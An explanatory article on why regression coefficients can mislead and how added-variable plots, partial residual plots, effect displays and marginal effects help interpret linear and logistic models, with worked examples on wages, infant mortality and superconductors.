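# Plots and Approximations for Understanding Simple Models When Coefficients Mislead

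## What does a coefficient say, and when is it not enough?

A linear model predicts an outcome by multiplying each of its inputs, called features, by a fixed number, called a coefficient, and adding the results. Medicine, credit scoring and the social sciences rely on such models, partly because anyone can print the coefficients and read them. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025) gives the usual view that a coefficient's sign shows the direction of a feature's influence and its size shows the degree. Some other models are also considered readable. An additive model puts each feature through its own curve and adds the results, while a small decision tree or a rule list makes a prediction through a few if-then conditions. All of these models are simple in the sense that a person can list and read their parameters.

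Researchers nevertheless plot, summarise and approximate simple models. A post-hoc method is a plot, summary or approximation computed from a model after it is fitted. Such methods are useful even for a readable model because the number in front of a feature is the answer to one narrow question, and readers often have a different question.

### The definition

A linear model with q features has the form

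ŷ = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b_q x_q

where ŷ is the prediction and b₀, the intercept, is the prediction when every feature equals zero. Each of the other b's is a coefficient, or weight. The lecture notes *Interpreting Regressors* define b₁ as a difference between two means: the mean outcome when the first feature equals x₁ + 1, minus the mean outcome when it equals x₁, with every other feature at the same value in both. "Holding the other features fixed" refers to that last condition. For the fitted formula this is plain arithmetic. Enter two inputs that differ by one unit in x₁ and in nothing else, subtract, and the answer is b₁.

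The "held constant" reading of a coefficient may not describe anything in the data. The statistician David Hoaglin, in a message reproduced in *Understanding regression models and regression coefficients* (2013), a post on Andrew Gelman's blog, complained that textbooks do students a disservice by teaching this reading, because in real data one usually cannot change one predictor without changing the others. Hardin (2016), in *Regressions are commonly misinterpreted*, asked in reply whether the wording misleads anyone. Least squares, the standard fitting method, partly supports Hoaglin's point. It estimates b₁ from the part of x₁ that the other features cannot predict linearly, and when that part is small, the coefficient describes a kind of variation that the data hardly contain.

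Logistic regression extends the linear model to outcomes that either happen or do not. The weighted sum now gives the logarithm of the odds, where p is the probability of the outcome:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b_q x_q

A link function is the fixed function that relates a model's weighted sum to its predicted mean. In logistic regression, it is the log-odds, or logit. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) describes a logistic regression coefficient as the change in the log-odds for one more unit of the feature, with the other features unchanged. If the coefficient is 0.7, one more unit therefore roughly doubles the odds, whatever they were before.

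### Where direct reading fails

The simplest way a coefficient can mislead is through its variable's units. *Percentage Coefficient (bp)* (2024) gives the example of annual income, which an analyst may record in dollars or in thousands of dollars. Using thousands makes the coefficient a thousand times larger but doesn't change the model's predictions.

Collinearity, or strong correlation among features, is a more serious problem. If two features nearly always move together, the data contain few cases that could show the effect of each alone. The usual measure is the variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of a feature's variance explained by regressing it on the other features. The sampling variance of the feature's coefficient grows in proportion to this factor, and a common rule of thumb treats values above 10 as severe.

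*The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* (Sharma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses 81 features of materials' chemical composition to predict the temperature at which they become superconducting. When the model was refitted on 500 resampled datasets of 810 materials each, the weights varied across datasets by at least their average size. With 16,200 materials per dataset, most of that noise disappeared. The model then predicted about as well on new data (R² of 0.735) as on its training data (0.738), so it was not overfitting. But the mean atomic mass and the geometric mean atomic mass still had weights of opposite sign, even though they measure almost the same thing and correlate with the outcome in the same direction. The weighted mean of the atomic radius had one of the largest weights in the model and a variance inflation factor of around 10,000.

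More data removed the noise but not the opposite signs. Sharma and colleagues trace both to the same source. When two standardised features have a strong positive correlation r, their sum varies much more than their difference, with variances in the ratio 1 + r to 1 − r. Least squares divides each direction's association with the target by the variance in that direction, so a small association with the difference becomes a large weight, positive on one feature and negative on the other.

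Adding or removing a feature can also reverse the sign of another. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, gives the case of flu risk and vaccination: the association can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or immunodeficiency. People in those groups are at higher risk and may be likelier to get the vaccine, so without the indicators the vaccination coefficient absorbs some of their risk. (A feature unrelated to the outcome can even earn a large weight by cancelling noise in another; such features are suppressors.)

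A single coefficient cannot show how the slope of a curve changes. Hotel bookings in a tourist city, for example, may rise with the temperature up to midsummer heat and fall beyond it. *Linear Regression in a Nonlinear World* (Kunievsky, 2025) shows that the coefficient is a weighted average of the true slopes if the feature's relationships with the other features are linear, and a biased version of that average if they are not. The average also depends on the sample. If y = x², a straight line fitted to values of x spread evenly around 0 has slope 0, while one fitted to values spread evenly around 1 has slope 2. *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* (Lin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) points out more generally that the coefficients of the best linear approximation can change when the distribution of the features changes.

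An interaction means that the effect of one feature on the prediction depends on the value of another. If a model contains the terms b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₁x₂, one more unit of x₁ adds b₁ + b₃x₂. The coefficient b₁ alone is the effect only when x₂ is zero, which is impossible if x₂ is a patient's body weight.

When the output scale is nonlinear, equal changes in the weighted sum can change the prediction by different amounts, even when the sum is short and simple. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives a five-item score for the risk that a released prisoner will be arrested again. Going from 0 points to 1 raises the predicted risk from 26.9 to 50.0 percent, but going from 3 to 4 raises it only from 88.1 to 95.3 percent.

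Finally, a model may have too many terms to take in. Rudin cites an estimate from psychology that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two, and the superconductor model has 81 terms. *Aligned explanations in neural networks* (2026) counts linear models as inherently readable but notes that they often need many features to predict well, which makes them harder to read.

### A wage regression

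Several of these problems appear together in *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*, a tutorial for the Python machine-learning library scikit-learn. It uses data on 534 workers from the 1985 US Current Population Survey to predict the base-10 logarithm of hourly wage. Four of the model's coefficients appear below. The first column of numbers comes from the tutorial, and the other two are calculated from its figures.

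| Feature | Coefficient | Change in predicted wage per unit | Coefficient × standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not a union member | −0.117 | −24% | −0.05 |
| Education, years | 0.055 | +13% | 0.14 |
| Experience, years | 0.035 | +8% | 0.43 |
| Age, years | −0.031 | −7% | −0.36 |

Union membership has the largest raw coefficient in absolute value, but it is a yes-or-no feature, so one unit covers its whole range, whereas the workers' ages run from 18 to 64. Multiplying each coefficient by its feature's standard deviation puts the coefficients on a common scale, and experience, age and education then rank highest.

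The tutorial mistakenly describes the education coefficient as 0.055 dollars an hour for each year of schooling. The model predicts the logarithm of the wage, so each extra year multiplies the predicted wage by 10 to the power 0.055, or about 1.13. For someone earning ten dollars an hour, that is an increase of about $1.34, rather than the five cents that the tutorial's description implies.

Older workers in the sample earn more on average, yet the coefficient for age is negative. The tutorial explains that a plain comparison of wages by age lets the other features vary, while the coefficient holds them constant. It also notes that age and experience are strongly correlated. In all five rows of data shown, experience equals age minus education minus six. The averages for the 534 workers fit the same formula to within a hundredth of a year, so experience was evidently calculated from age and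 education, with perhaps a few exceptions. The age coefficient therefore describes a change that hardly anyone in these data could undergo, which is growing a year older while schooling and experience both stay the same.

The formula also shows how little the data determine the coefficients. For every worker who fits it, deleting age from the model, subtracting 0.031 from the coefficients of education and experience, and adjusting the intercept gives exactly the same predictions. Education then has a coefficient of 0.024, so a year of schooling is worth under 6 percent instead of 13. This is a fair answer to Hardin. Someone who reads "held constant" as a description of real workers will make a large mistake.

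Refitting the model on different parts of the data gave a similar result. The coefficients of age and experience fell into two clusters, with one positive whenever the other was negative. The tutorial then tries two common remedies. Ridge regression penalises the squares of the coefficients. With a penalty chosen for good prediction, the coefficients of age and experience were both positive and smaller, and the model predicted about as well as before. The lasso penalises absolute values instead, and it set one of the two coefficients to zero. An analyst could therefore report a negative coefficient for age or a positive one, depending on a technical setting. Ridge coefficients vary less from sample to sample, but Sharma and colleagues warn that their pattern can change considerably with the strength of the penalty while accuracy stays nearly the same, so analysts cannot use accuracy to decide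 which pattern to believe.

### Two features, two numbers

A smaller example isolates the difficulty. Take the model

f = 3x₁ − 2x₂

in which both features have mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is 0.8, and the relation between them is a straight line. Nobody has to estimate anything here, since the formula is given.

The coefficient of −2 on x₂ means that f falls by 2 when x₂ rises by one unit and x₁ stays fixed. But x₁ and x₂ are correlated, so cases with x₂ one unit higher also have x₁ higher by 0.8 on average. Their predictions are therefore higher by 3 × 0.8 − 2 = 0.4 on average, even though x₂ has a negative coefficient.

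Both numbers are correct. They differ because −2 describes the formula with x₁ held fixed, while +0.4 describes a population in which x₁ changes along with the other predictor. Noise cannot explain the difference, because the data contain none, and the collinearity is mild by the usual standard (a variance inflation factor of about 2.8).

### The function, the data and the world

It helps to separate three questions. The first, about the function, is how the output responds when somebody changes an input. The second, about the data, is how the output varies across the cases that actually occur. The third, about the world, is what is true of wages, flu or superconductors themselves, including what would happen if someone intervened. In the two-feature example, the answers for x₂ are −2 for the function and +0.4 for the data. The example does not yet answer the question about the world, because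 it contains only a model's output and no outcome.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice between the first two questions depends on the application. An applicant who was refused a loan wants to know what would change the bank's decision, which depends only on the bank's function. A biologist looking for genes that influence the response to a cancer drug has little interest in one particular fitted model, because several correlated genes may carry the same information and a model that uses only one of them would hide the rest.

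But the biologist ultimately wants to learn about the world, and drawing conclusions about it from the data takes further assumptions. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes auditing a model from scientific inference, which uses the model to learn about the phenomenon. An auditor may have good reason to care how a model behaves on feature combinations that never occur, but a scientist usually should not. The paper's example is a regression of Portuguese students' mathematics grades on their grades in Portuguese, with a coefficient of 0.77 and a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.91. We can use the coefficient to learn about students only if the model's assumptions hold and the model predicts well, and even then it measures an association. A neural network with all the available features cut the squared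 error from 16.0 to 8.9, so the one-feature model leaves out a good deal.

The statistician Leo Breiman made a harsher version of this complaint. According to *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), he saw researchers use the p-values of coefficients to decide which variables had causal relevance, without knowing whether the model fitted the data. Even a good fit would not have justified those causal conclusions. In the wage data, able people may stay in school longer and also earn more at any level of schooling. If so, the education coefficient overstates how much an extra year of school would raise a given person's wage. The same problem arises in current work on neural networks. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) sorts questions about these networks into associational, interventional and counterfactual ones, on the grounds that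 each kind needs different evidence.

### The dispute over simple models

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, people should use a simple model they can read and understand directly, in place of a black box with an explanation attached. An explanation that imitates a black box must be wrong somewhere, Rudin argues, because if it matched the black box everywhere, the black box would be unnecessary. The main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict re-offending from more than 130 factors. A list of three if-then rules about age, sex and prior offences did about as well on data from Broward County, Florida. Rudin would also rename many explanations "summary statistics of predictions". The name suits plots of simple models too, since they are summaries and leave things out.

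Lipton is more sceptical of the word "interpretable", and splits transparency into three properties. Simulatability means that a person can take in the whole model and work through a prediction in reasonable time. Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training method, for example whether it provably arrives at a unique solution. Linear models do well on algorithmic transparency. They lose simulatability when they have too many features, and decomposability when the features are heavily engineered, as they often must be for a linear model to match a neural network's performance. Lipton concludes that linear models are not strictly more interpretable than deep networks.

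The two positions are closer than they look, because Rudin defends sparse models with meaningful features, which pass Lipton's first two tests, and never claims that every linear model is readable. But Rudin's argument does not address the fragility of the vaccination coefficient. The model with two features is already very sparse, yet x₂ has a coefficient of −2 and a slope of +0.4. Reading the model directly gives a faithful account of the function but does not show how the features move together, because that information is in the data, not the model.

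Salih and Wang (2024), in *Are Linear Regression Models White Box and Interpretable?*, go further than Lipton. They list eight difficulties, including curvature, collinearity, scaling and fairness, and recommend treating linear models like complex ones when explaining them. They are right about curvature and collinearity but overreach elsewhere, most clearly when they claim that linear regression offers no local explanation, meaning an explanation of a single prediction. Their example is a client who wants to know which entries on a mortgage form led to a rejection.

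But a linear prediction is a sum of visible terms. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) treats the coefficient times the feature's value as the natural local attribution for such a model. In *Explain Individual Predictions*, Molnar computes these terms for a model of daily bicycle rentals. The model predicted 1,571 rentals for one day, against an average of 4,504, and the terms show that the prediction was low because the temperature was 2 degrees and the day came early in a period of rising demand. The mortgage client could be given the same kind of list. Its terms would have every problem the coefficients have, including collinearity, but they would add up exactly to the prediction.

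Dividing a standardised coefficient by the feature's standard deviation restores the reading in original units, which Salih and Wang say standardising destroys. Logistic regression with two classes also shows how features contribute to each class, although they say logistic regression does not. The log-odds of one class are the log-odds of the other with the sign reversed, so a term that adds 0.5 to one subtracts 0.5 from the other. As for fairness, a biased model can be perfectly readable, and someone may find the bias by reading it.

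Salih and Wang concede that all their points could apply to any machine-learning model, which weakens the case for treating linear models as no easier to interpret than the rest. A deep network has the same problems with correlated features, and it lacks a linear model's short list of terms to start from. They also accept that a coefficient measures the size and direction of an effect when the features are not collinear and the relationship is linear. In both the wage data and the superconductor data, the features are collinear.

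## How can a regression with curves and interactions be drawn?

When a regression has only one feature, a scatter plot with the fitted line shows nearly everything in the model. With several features, a scatter plot of the outcome against one of them mixes in the effects of the others. In the two-feature example, the plot of f against x₂ has an upward slope of 0.4, although the coefficient of x₂ is −2. Statisticians have several ways to draw one feature's effect while accounting for the others.

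### Added-variable plots

An added-variable plot displays one coefficient together with the data behind it. It uses residuals, which are the differences between actual values and a model's predictions. Fox (2022), in *Regression Graphics*, gives the procedure for a feature x₁:

1. Regress the outcome on every feature except x₁ and keep the residuals.
2. Regress x₁ on those same other features and keep the residuals.
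3. Plot the outcome's residuals (vertical axis) against the feature's residuals (horizontal axis).

The horizontal axis then shows the part of x₁ that the other features cannot predict linearly. A least-squares line through the points has the same slope, b₁, and the same residuals as the full regression.

Econometricians call the equality of the slopes the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, after papers that *Linear Model and Extensions* dates to 1933 and 1963. *The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors* (2020) traces the result back to Yule in 1907. It follows from linear algebra alone, so it holds even when a linear model describes the data badly. But the usual standard error comes out slightly too small if the plot is treated as an ordinary one-feature regression, because that calculation leaves out the degrees of freedom used to remove the other features.

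In the two-feature example, regressing x₂ on x₁ leaves x₂ − 0.8x₁, and regressing f on x₁ leaves −2(x₂ − 0.8x₁), so the points lie on a line with slope −2. They are also less spread out horizontally than the original data, since the standard deviation of x₂ is 1 and that of x₂ − 0.8x₁ is only 0.6. The squared ratio of these standard deviations is 2.8, the variance inflation factor from the previous section. *Elliptical Insights* (2013) shows that this relation holds in general, so the narrowing of the cloud shows collinearity. The coefficient's standard error equals the standard deviation of the regression's residuals divided by the square root of the summed squares of the horizontal positions, so a narrower cloud makes the slope less certain.

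The plot also shows which cases determine the coefficient. Points far to the left or right have the most leverage on the slope, and one that lies off the trend of the others can tilt the line by itself. A table of coefficients may not show whether a slope depends on one odd case or is supported by hundreds.

*Elliptical Insights* applies the method to data on heart damage, coffee and stress. In a plain scatter plot, people who drink more coffee have more heart damage, and the confidence interval for the slope excludes zero. In the added-variable plot, which removes the linear effect of stress, the slope for coffee is negative, but its confidence interval includes zero, so the data are weak evidence that coffee protects against heart damage. The adjustment also depends on how well the researchers measured stress. Adding random noise to the stress scores moved the coefficient for coffee back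 towards its value in the regression without stress.

Added-variable plots are a poor way to look for curves. Their horizontal axis shows what remains of the feature x₁ after adjusting for the other features, so a bend at one value of x₁ need not appear at any one place on the plot. Fox, citing the statistician Dennis Cook, warns that these plots are biased towards showing straight lines.

### Partial residual plots

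A partial residual plot, or component-plus-residual plot, keeps the feature itself on the horizontal axis. For each case i, the analyst takes the residual eᵢ from the full regression and adds back the feature's own fitted component:

partial residual = bⱼxᵢⱼ + eᵢ

A least-squares line through these points again has slope bⱼ. If the true relation is curved, bⱼxᵢⱼ contains only the straight part and the bend remains in the residuals, so adding the two restores the curve. Analysts usually draw a smooth curve through the points and compare it with the line.

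An ordinary plot of residuals against the feature can also show that something is wrong, but Fox points out that it cannot distinguish a curve that keeps rising from one that turns around. In the earlier example of y = x², the fitted line is flat for x from −1 to 1 and rises for x from 0 to 2, but the residuals form the same U shape in both cases. Adding back the fitted component gives a U in the first case and a rising curve in the second. The distinction matters for repairing the model because a transformation such as a logarithm can straighten a curve that keeps rising but not a U.

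The restored curve is accurate only under certain conditions. Cook worked them out in 1993 for a model in which one feature, x₁, may have a curved effect and the others have straight ones. The partial residuals follow the true curve if the effect of x₁ is straight, or if each of the other features is linearly related to x₁. If x₂ instead closely follows the square of x₁, the regression can use x₂ to fit the missing curve in x₁. This leaves less of the curve in the residuals, so the plot understates it. In the two-feature example, the relation between x₁ and x₂ is a straight line, so this problem would not arise.

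According to Fox, only strongly curved relations among the features cause serious problems in practice. Transforming the features to straighten these relations helps. Cook's CERES plot is a more robust version that allows for curved relations, but Fox finds that it usually gives very similar results.

Partial residual plots need a further condition in logistic regression. Cook and Croos-Dabrera (1998), in *Partial residual plots in generalized linear models*, find that the plots seem to work well where the predicted mean stays away from its extremes, so that the link function is close to a straight line. The other features must still be linearly related to the plotted one. A model of a rare disease would fail the condition on the mean, because nearly all its predicted probabilities are close to zero. A CERES plot would not help, because it needs the same condition.

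Partial residual plots also hide collinearity. In the two-feature example, the horizontal spread is the full standard deviation of 1, whereas the added-variable plot shows the spread of 0.6 that determines the coefficient. The slope in a partial residual plot can therefore look more certain than it is when the data are noisy.

### Predictor effect displays

Neither plot, in its traditional form, deals well with interactions. A feature that interacts with others has several coefficients, and each means little without the rest. John Fox introduced effect displays for such models in 1987. Fox and Weisberg reworked them into predictor effect displays in *Visualizing Fit and Lack of Fit in Complex Regression Models* (2018). A predictor here is an original variable such as income, even if the model represents it by a logarithm or several polynomial terms.

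The analyst chooses one predictor to examine, the focal predictor. The predictors that interact with it form the conditioning group, and the rest form the fixed group. The software holds each numeric predictor in the fixed group at a typical value, usually its mean, and averages over the categories of each categorical one in proportion to their number of cases. Each predictor in the conditioning group takes several values. For every combination of those values, the software draws the model's predictions across the range of the focal predictor as a curve.

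If the focal predictor has no interactions and enters the model directly, its plot is a straight line whose slope is the coefficient. For x₂ in the two-feature example, holding x₁ at its mean of 0 gives the line −2x₂. The plot is more useful when the model has curves or interactions, as in Fox and Weisberg's example of infant mortality.

### Infant mortality and national income

The data cover 192 states around 2011, divided into three groups: members of the OECD (an organization of mostly rich countries), African states, and all others. The model predicts the natural logarithm of infant deaths per 1,000 live births from the logarithm of GDP per person in US dollars, with a level and slope that can differ by group. It has six coefficients and an R² of 0.84.

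| Term | Coefficient | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 6.476 | 1.310 |
| Other states | 0.943 | 1.345 |
| African states | −0.046 | 1.366 |
| log GDP | −0.485 | 0.126 |
| Other states × log GDP | −0.059 | 0.131 |
| African states × log GDP | 0.142 | 0.138 |

The OECD is the reference group, so the coefficient of log GDP is the slope for the OECD. Adding a group's interaction term to that coefficient gives the slope for each of the other two groups. The predictions below also come from the table, by adding up the terms and undoing the logarithm.

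| Group | Slope for log GDP | Predicted deaths at $100 | Predicted deaths at $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | −0.485 | 70 | 7 |
| Other states | −0.485 − 0.059 = −0.543 | 137 | 11 |
| African states | −0.485 + 0.142 = −0.343 | 128 | 26 |

Since both variables are logarithms, the slopes describe proportional changes. For each doubling of GDP per person, predicted mortality is about 29 percent lower in the OECD, 31 percent lower in the other states and 21 percent lower in Africa.

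At a GDP of $10,000 per person, predicted mortality in an African state is about three and a half times that in an OECD state. The coefficient for African states doesn't show this because it is the difference between the two groups when log GDP is zero, which means a GDP of one dollar per person. It is −0.046, tiny beside its standard error, so someone who reads only the coefficients could easily conclude that the groups hardly differ. The effect display draws a curve for each group, with GDP on the horizontal axis. Fox and Weisberg report that mortality falls with GDP in all three groups, but less steeply in Africa, and that at any GDP except the very lowest, it is lowest in the OECD and highest in Africa.

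The table also obscures the evidence that the slopes differ. An analyst might drop both interaction terms because neither is statistically significant (the p-values are 0.65 and 0.30), but both compare a group with the OECD, whose slope is the least certain of the three. The table does not report the comparison between Africa and the other states. The standard errors of these two slopes can be calculated from those in the table, because the model fits each group's line to that group's states alone, which makes the sampling errors of the three slopes independent. They are about 0.055 for Africa and 0.036 for the other states. The two slopes differ by 0.20, or about three standard errors of the difference.

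The display includes confidence intervals. The interval for OECD countries at a GDP of $100 per person is very wide, roughly 17 to 295 deaths per 1,000 based on the standard errors in the table. No OECD country is nearly that poor, so the prediction of 70 is an extrapolation from richer members. Small tick marks along the bottom of the GDP plot show the countries' GDPs but not which group each country belongs to.

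Fox and Weisberg also add partial residuals to these displays, with a separate panel for each group, to show why the model needs logarithms. With mortality and GDP both on their original scales, the points for the African and other states clearly do not follow the fitted lines. They follow them much better after the transformation. Equatorial Guinea also stands out in the untransformed plot, with both a high GDP per person and high infant mortality. Fox and Weisberg left it out of the model above, so the slope of −0.343 for African states excludes their most conspicuous exception.

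### Why the fixed values usually do not matter

The infant mortality model has no fixed group, since its two predictors interact. Most models do have one. On the scale of the weighted sum, the choice of typical values for that group changes only the height of the curve, because terms that do not involve the focal predictor contribute the same amount at every point along the horizontal axis.

In *Visualization of Regression Models Using visreg*, Breheny and Burchett (2017) plot a regression of ozone concentration on sunlight, wind and temperature. They draw the line for predicted ozone against wind three times, with temperature held at 50, 79 and 100 degrees Fahrenheit. The line is higher at higher temperatures, but its slope is the same each time.

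The confidence band is wider at 50 and 100 degrees than at 79, because the data contain few very cold or very hot days. At 50 degrees it is narrowest for strong winds, since cold days in these data tend to be windy, and at 100 degrees it widens for strong winds. A reader interested only in how much ozone changes with wind can use what Breheny and Burchett call a contrast plot, which shows the difference from the prediction at a reference wind speed. The other predictors cancel out, so the height of the curve doesn't depend on their values.

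After a nonlinear link, changing the fixed values of the other predictors can make the curve steeper or flatter as well as higher, because equal steps in log-odds are unequal steps in probability. Fox and Weisberg's software therefore uses a compromise by default. It keeps the log-odds spacing on the vertical axis, so the curve's shape does not depend on the fixed values, but labels the axis with probabilities. *Predictor Effects Graphics Gallery* (Fox and Weisberg, 2018) illustrates this with a model of trees blown down in a storm.

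A logistic model of 1,421 psychology students predicts whether a student would volunteer for an experiment from sex, neuroticism and extraversion. It has a nonlinear link and an interaction between the two personality scores. The slope for neuroticism in log-odds is 0.111 − 0.0086 × extraversion, so the printed coefficient of 0.111 is the slope at an extraversion score of zero, which is below the sample's lowest score of 2. At the average score of 12.4 the slope is nearly zero, and above about 13 it is negative. The effect display shows this reversal clearly, with lines that rise for introverted students and fall for extraverted ones.

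The published probability version of this figure appears to contain an error. Its axis for sex runs from 0.585 to 0.615, yet only 42 percent of the students volunteered. With both personality scores at their means, the coefficients give probabilities of about 0.44 for women and 0.38 for men. Treating those probabilities as log-odds and converting them again gives 0.61 and 0.59, which would fit the axis.

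### Term effects and the number of panels

Fox's earlier displays were organized by the model's terms instead of its predictors. If a interacts with both b and c, the older method draws one plot for a and b, averaging over c, and another for a and c, averaging over b. But the slope for a depends on c, so the shape of the first plot changes with the value the analyst chooses for c. A predictor effect display for a lets both b and c vary, which removes this arbitrary choice. Fox and Weisberg prefer it mainly for this reason.

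The display needs one curve for each combination of the conditioning predictors' values, or G₁ × G₂ × … curves if the predictors take G₁, G₂ and so on different values. In one version of the storm model, the effect of a tree's diameter depends on both its species and the severity of the storm. Nine species and three levels of severity require 27 curves. Fox and Weisberg make them readable by giving each species its own panel with three lines. They also draw three panels with nine species lines each, and call that version much more confusing. A third conditioning predictor with five values would raise the number of curves to 135.

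A contour plot or a three-dimensional surface can show the effects of two numeric predictors together, without fixing one of them at a few chosen values. Breheny and Burchett offer both, but note that there is no convenient way to add residuals or confidence intervals. *FINCH* (2025) shows interactions among many features by adding one feature at a time to a curve. The new feature's main effect moves the whole curve up or down by a constant, and the remaining difference is its interaction with the features already included. In the paper's bicycle-rental example, winter lowers the curve overall, and any change in the curve's shape is due to interaction.

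### False curves

An effect display shows the fitted model, so it cannot reveal an interaction that the analyst left out. Partial residuals can, but they may make the omission look like something else. For example, Fox and Weisberg predict the prestige of 98 Canadian occupations from average income, average education and type (blue-collar, white-collar or professional). In the partial residual plot for income, prestige rises quickly at low incomes and more slowly at high ones, so an analyst would naturally take the logarithm of income.

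When Fox and Weisberg split the same partial residuals by type of occupation, the relation within each type looks fairly straight, but the slopes differ. Prestige rises most steeply with income for blue-collar work, which clusters at low incomes, and least steeply for professional work, which tends to be better paid. The steep line at low incomes and the shallow line at high incomes together produce the apparent curve. Adding the interaction between income and type reduced the sum of squared residuals from 4,681 to 3,791, with a p-value below 0.0001. Fox and Weisberg advise treating this test with caution because they added the interaction after seeing the plot.

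Fox and Weisberg (2017), in *Examples of Effect Displays with Partial Residuals Using Contrived Regression Data*, generated 5,000 cases from the formula y = x₁ + x₂x₃ plus noise and fitted a model without the interaction. When the features were uncorrelated, the partial residual plots for single features showed no sign that the model was wrong. When the features had correlations of 0.5, the plots for x₂ and x₃ showed curves, although the formula contains no squared term. The curves appear because x₃ averages about 0.5x₂ among cases with a given x₂, so the omitted product x₂x₃ averages about 0.5x₂², a parabola. Plotting the partial residuals against x₂ at several values of x₃ revealed the interaction in both simulations.

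A missed curve can distort the plots for other features in the same way. When the true formula contained x₁² and the fitted model had only x₁, the plots for the correlated features x₂ and x₃ also bent slightly, and the effect was reportedly much stronger at a correlation of 0.9. *Conditional Visualization for Statistical Models* (2016) concludes from Cook's work that a partial residual plot for one feature is valid only if the model is reasonably accurate about the others. In 2018, Fox and Weisberg advised correcting one problem at a time and checking the plots again after each step, though by 2022 Fox thought this was rarely necessary. The occupational data support the cautious approach, because an analyst who took the logarithm of income at the first sign of a bend might never have looked for the interaction.

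## How does a logistic coefficient become a change in probability?

An effect display for a logistic regression shows predicted probability as a curve. Researchers often want a single number as well, such as how many percentage points another year of schooling adds to the chance of having a job. This number is called a marginal effect, and it is the change in the predicted outcome, on the outcome's own scale, for a small or unit change in one feature.

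The change in probability depends on the starting probability. A coefficient of 0.7 roughly doubles the odds, which raises a probability of 1 percent to 2 percent, 50 percent to 67 percent, and 90 percent to 95 percent.

### The slope of the curve

Let u be the model's weighted sum. The predicted probability is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

The slope of this curve, dp/du, is e^(−u) / (1 + e^(−u))², which simplifies to p(1 − p). One more unit of feature xⱼ adds bⱼ to u, so by the chain rule the marginal effect of xⱼ is

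∂p/∂xⱼ = bⱼ × p(1 − p)

The factor p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. Dividing a coefficient by 4 therefore gives its maximum slope, so a coefficient of 0.7 changes the probability by at most 17.5 percentage points per unit. At p = 0.01, the same coefficient gives a slope of about 0.7 percentage points per unit. Each feature's marginal effect depends on every feature in the model because p does.

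*Best Practices for Estimating, Interpreting, and Presenting Nonlinear Interaction Effects* (Mize 2019) gives an example from a survey of American parents aged about 28. The model predicts employment from education and sex, with the same education coefficient for mothers and fathers. At 20 years of schooling, another year raises the predicted probability of having a job by 1.4 percentage points for mothers but 0.5 for fathers, because nearly all fathers with that much schooling already have jobs.

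If the model also contains a product term b₃x₁x₂, the marginal effect of x₁ is (b₁ + b₃x₂) × p(1 − p).

### Summarising the slopes

A model has as many marginal effects for a feature as it has distinct predictions, so analysts need a summary. The marginal effect at the mean is the slope for an imaginary case with every feature at its average. An analyst can also choose the values, for example those of a 50-year-old woman. The average marginal effect (AME) is the mean of the slopes over all n cases:

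AMEⱼ = (1/n) × Σ bⱼ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

For a yes-or-no feature, the analyst predicts each case twice, with the feature at 1 and at 0, and averages the differences.

The two-feature example shows how far these summaries can differ while the coefficient of x₂ stays at −2. Suppose that f = 3x₁ − 2x₂ is now the log-odds of some outcome and that the features are jointly normal, still with a correlation of 0.8.

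| Marginal effect of x₂ | Change in probability |
|---|---|
| Slope at the mean (x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0) | −0.50 |
| Slope at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 | −0.39 |
| Slope at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 | −0.09 |
| Average slope over the population | −0.32 |
| Raising x₂ from 0 to 1, with x₁ = 0 | −0.38 |

The slope at the mean is the largest because the average case has a probability of exactly 0.5, where the curve is steepest. The value in the last row is smaller than the value in the first because the curve flattens as x₂ rises. The slope at a point can therefore be a poor estimate of how much the probability changes when x₂ rises by a whole unit.

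Mize prefers the AME as a default because it uses combinations of features that real people have, but adds that it rarely differs dramatically from the effect at the mean. In the example, the AME is about a third smaller. The average case may also not match any real person. Karaca-Mandic, Norton and Dowd (2012) note in *Interaction Terms in Nonlinear Models* that some researchers object to effects calculated for a person who is 30 percent female.

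Using the most common category instead of a proportion avoids a case that is partly in one category and partly in another, but the result can still be odd. Arel-Bundock, Greifer and Heiss (2024), in *How to Interpret Statistical Models Using marginaleffects for R and Python*, predict whether a country's officials are impartial from its continent, whether it is a democracy and how equally it distributes resources. Their "average country" is an African democracy with a 0.979 predicted probability of having impartial officials, while the average prediction for the 166 actual countries is 0.693.

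The AME can hide opposite effects because they cancel in the average. In a logistic example in *FormulaCompiler.jl and Margins.jl* (2026), a one-unit increase in a feature raises the probability by 1.5 percentage points on average, but the effect is positive in two groups and negative in the third. Reporting the effect for each group solves this problem when the analyst knows which groups to separate. *Follow or Surpass?* (2026), a study of who influenced whom among jazz trumpeters, averages effects over 2,652 pairs of players and also reports them at several levels of an interacting feature.

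### Standard errors and software

A marginal effect depends on all the estimated coefficients, so its standard error has to combine their uncertainties. In the delta method, the analyst uses calculus to find how much the marginal effect would change with each coefficient, collects these sensitivities in a vector g, and calculates √(gᵀVg), where V holds the estimated variances and covariances of the coefficients. The analyst can instead use simulation, drawing many sets of coefficients from their estimated sampling distribution, recalculating the marginal effect for each, and measuring the spread. Gotthardt and Steglich (2026), in *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model*, say that both methods target the same standard error and that the choice depends mostly on how much computation each requires.

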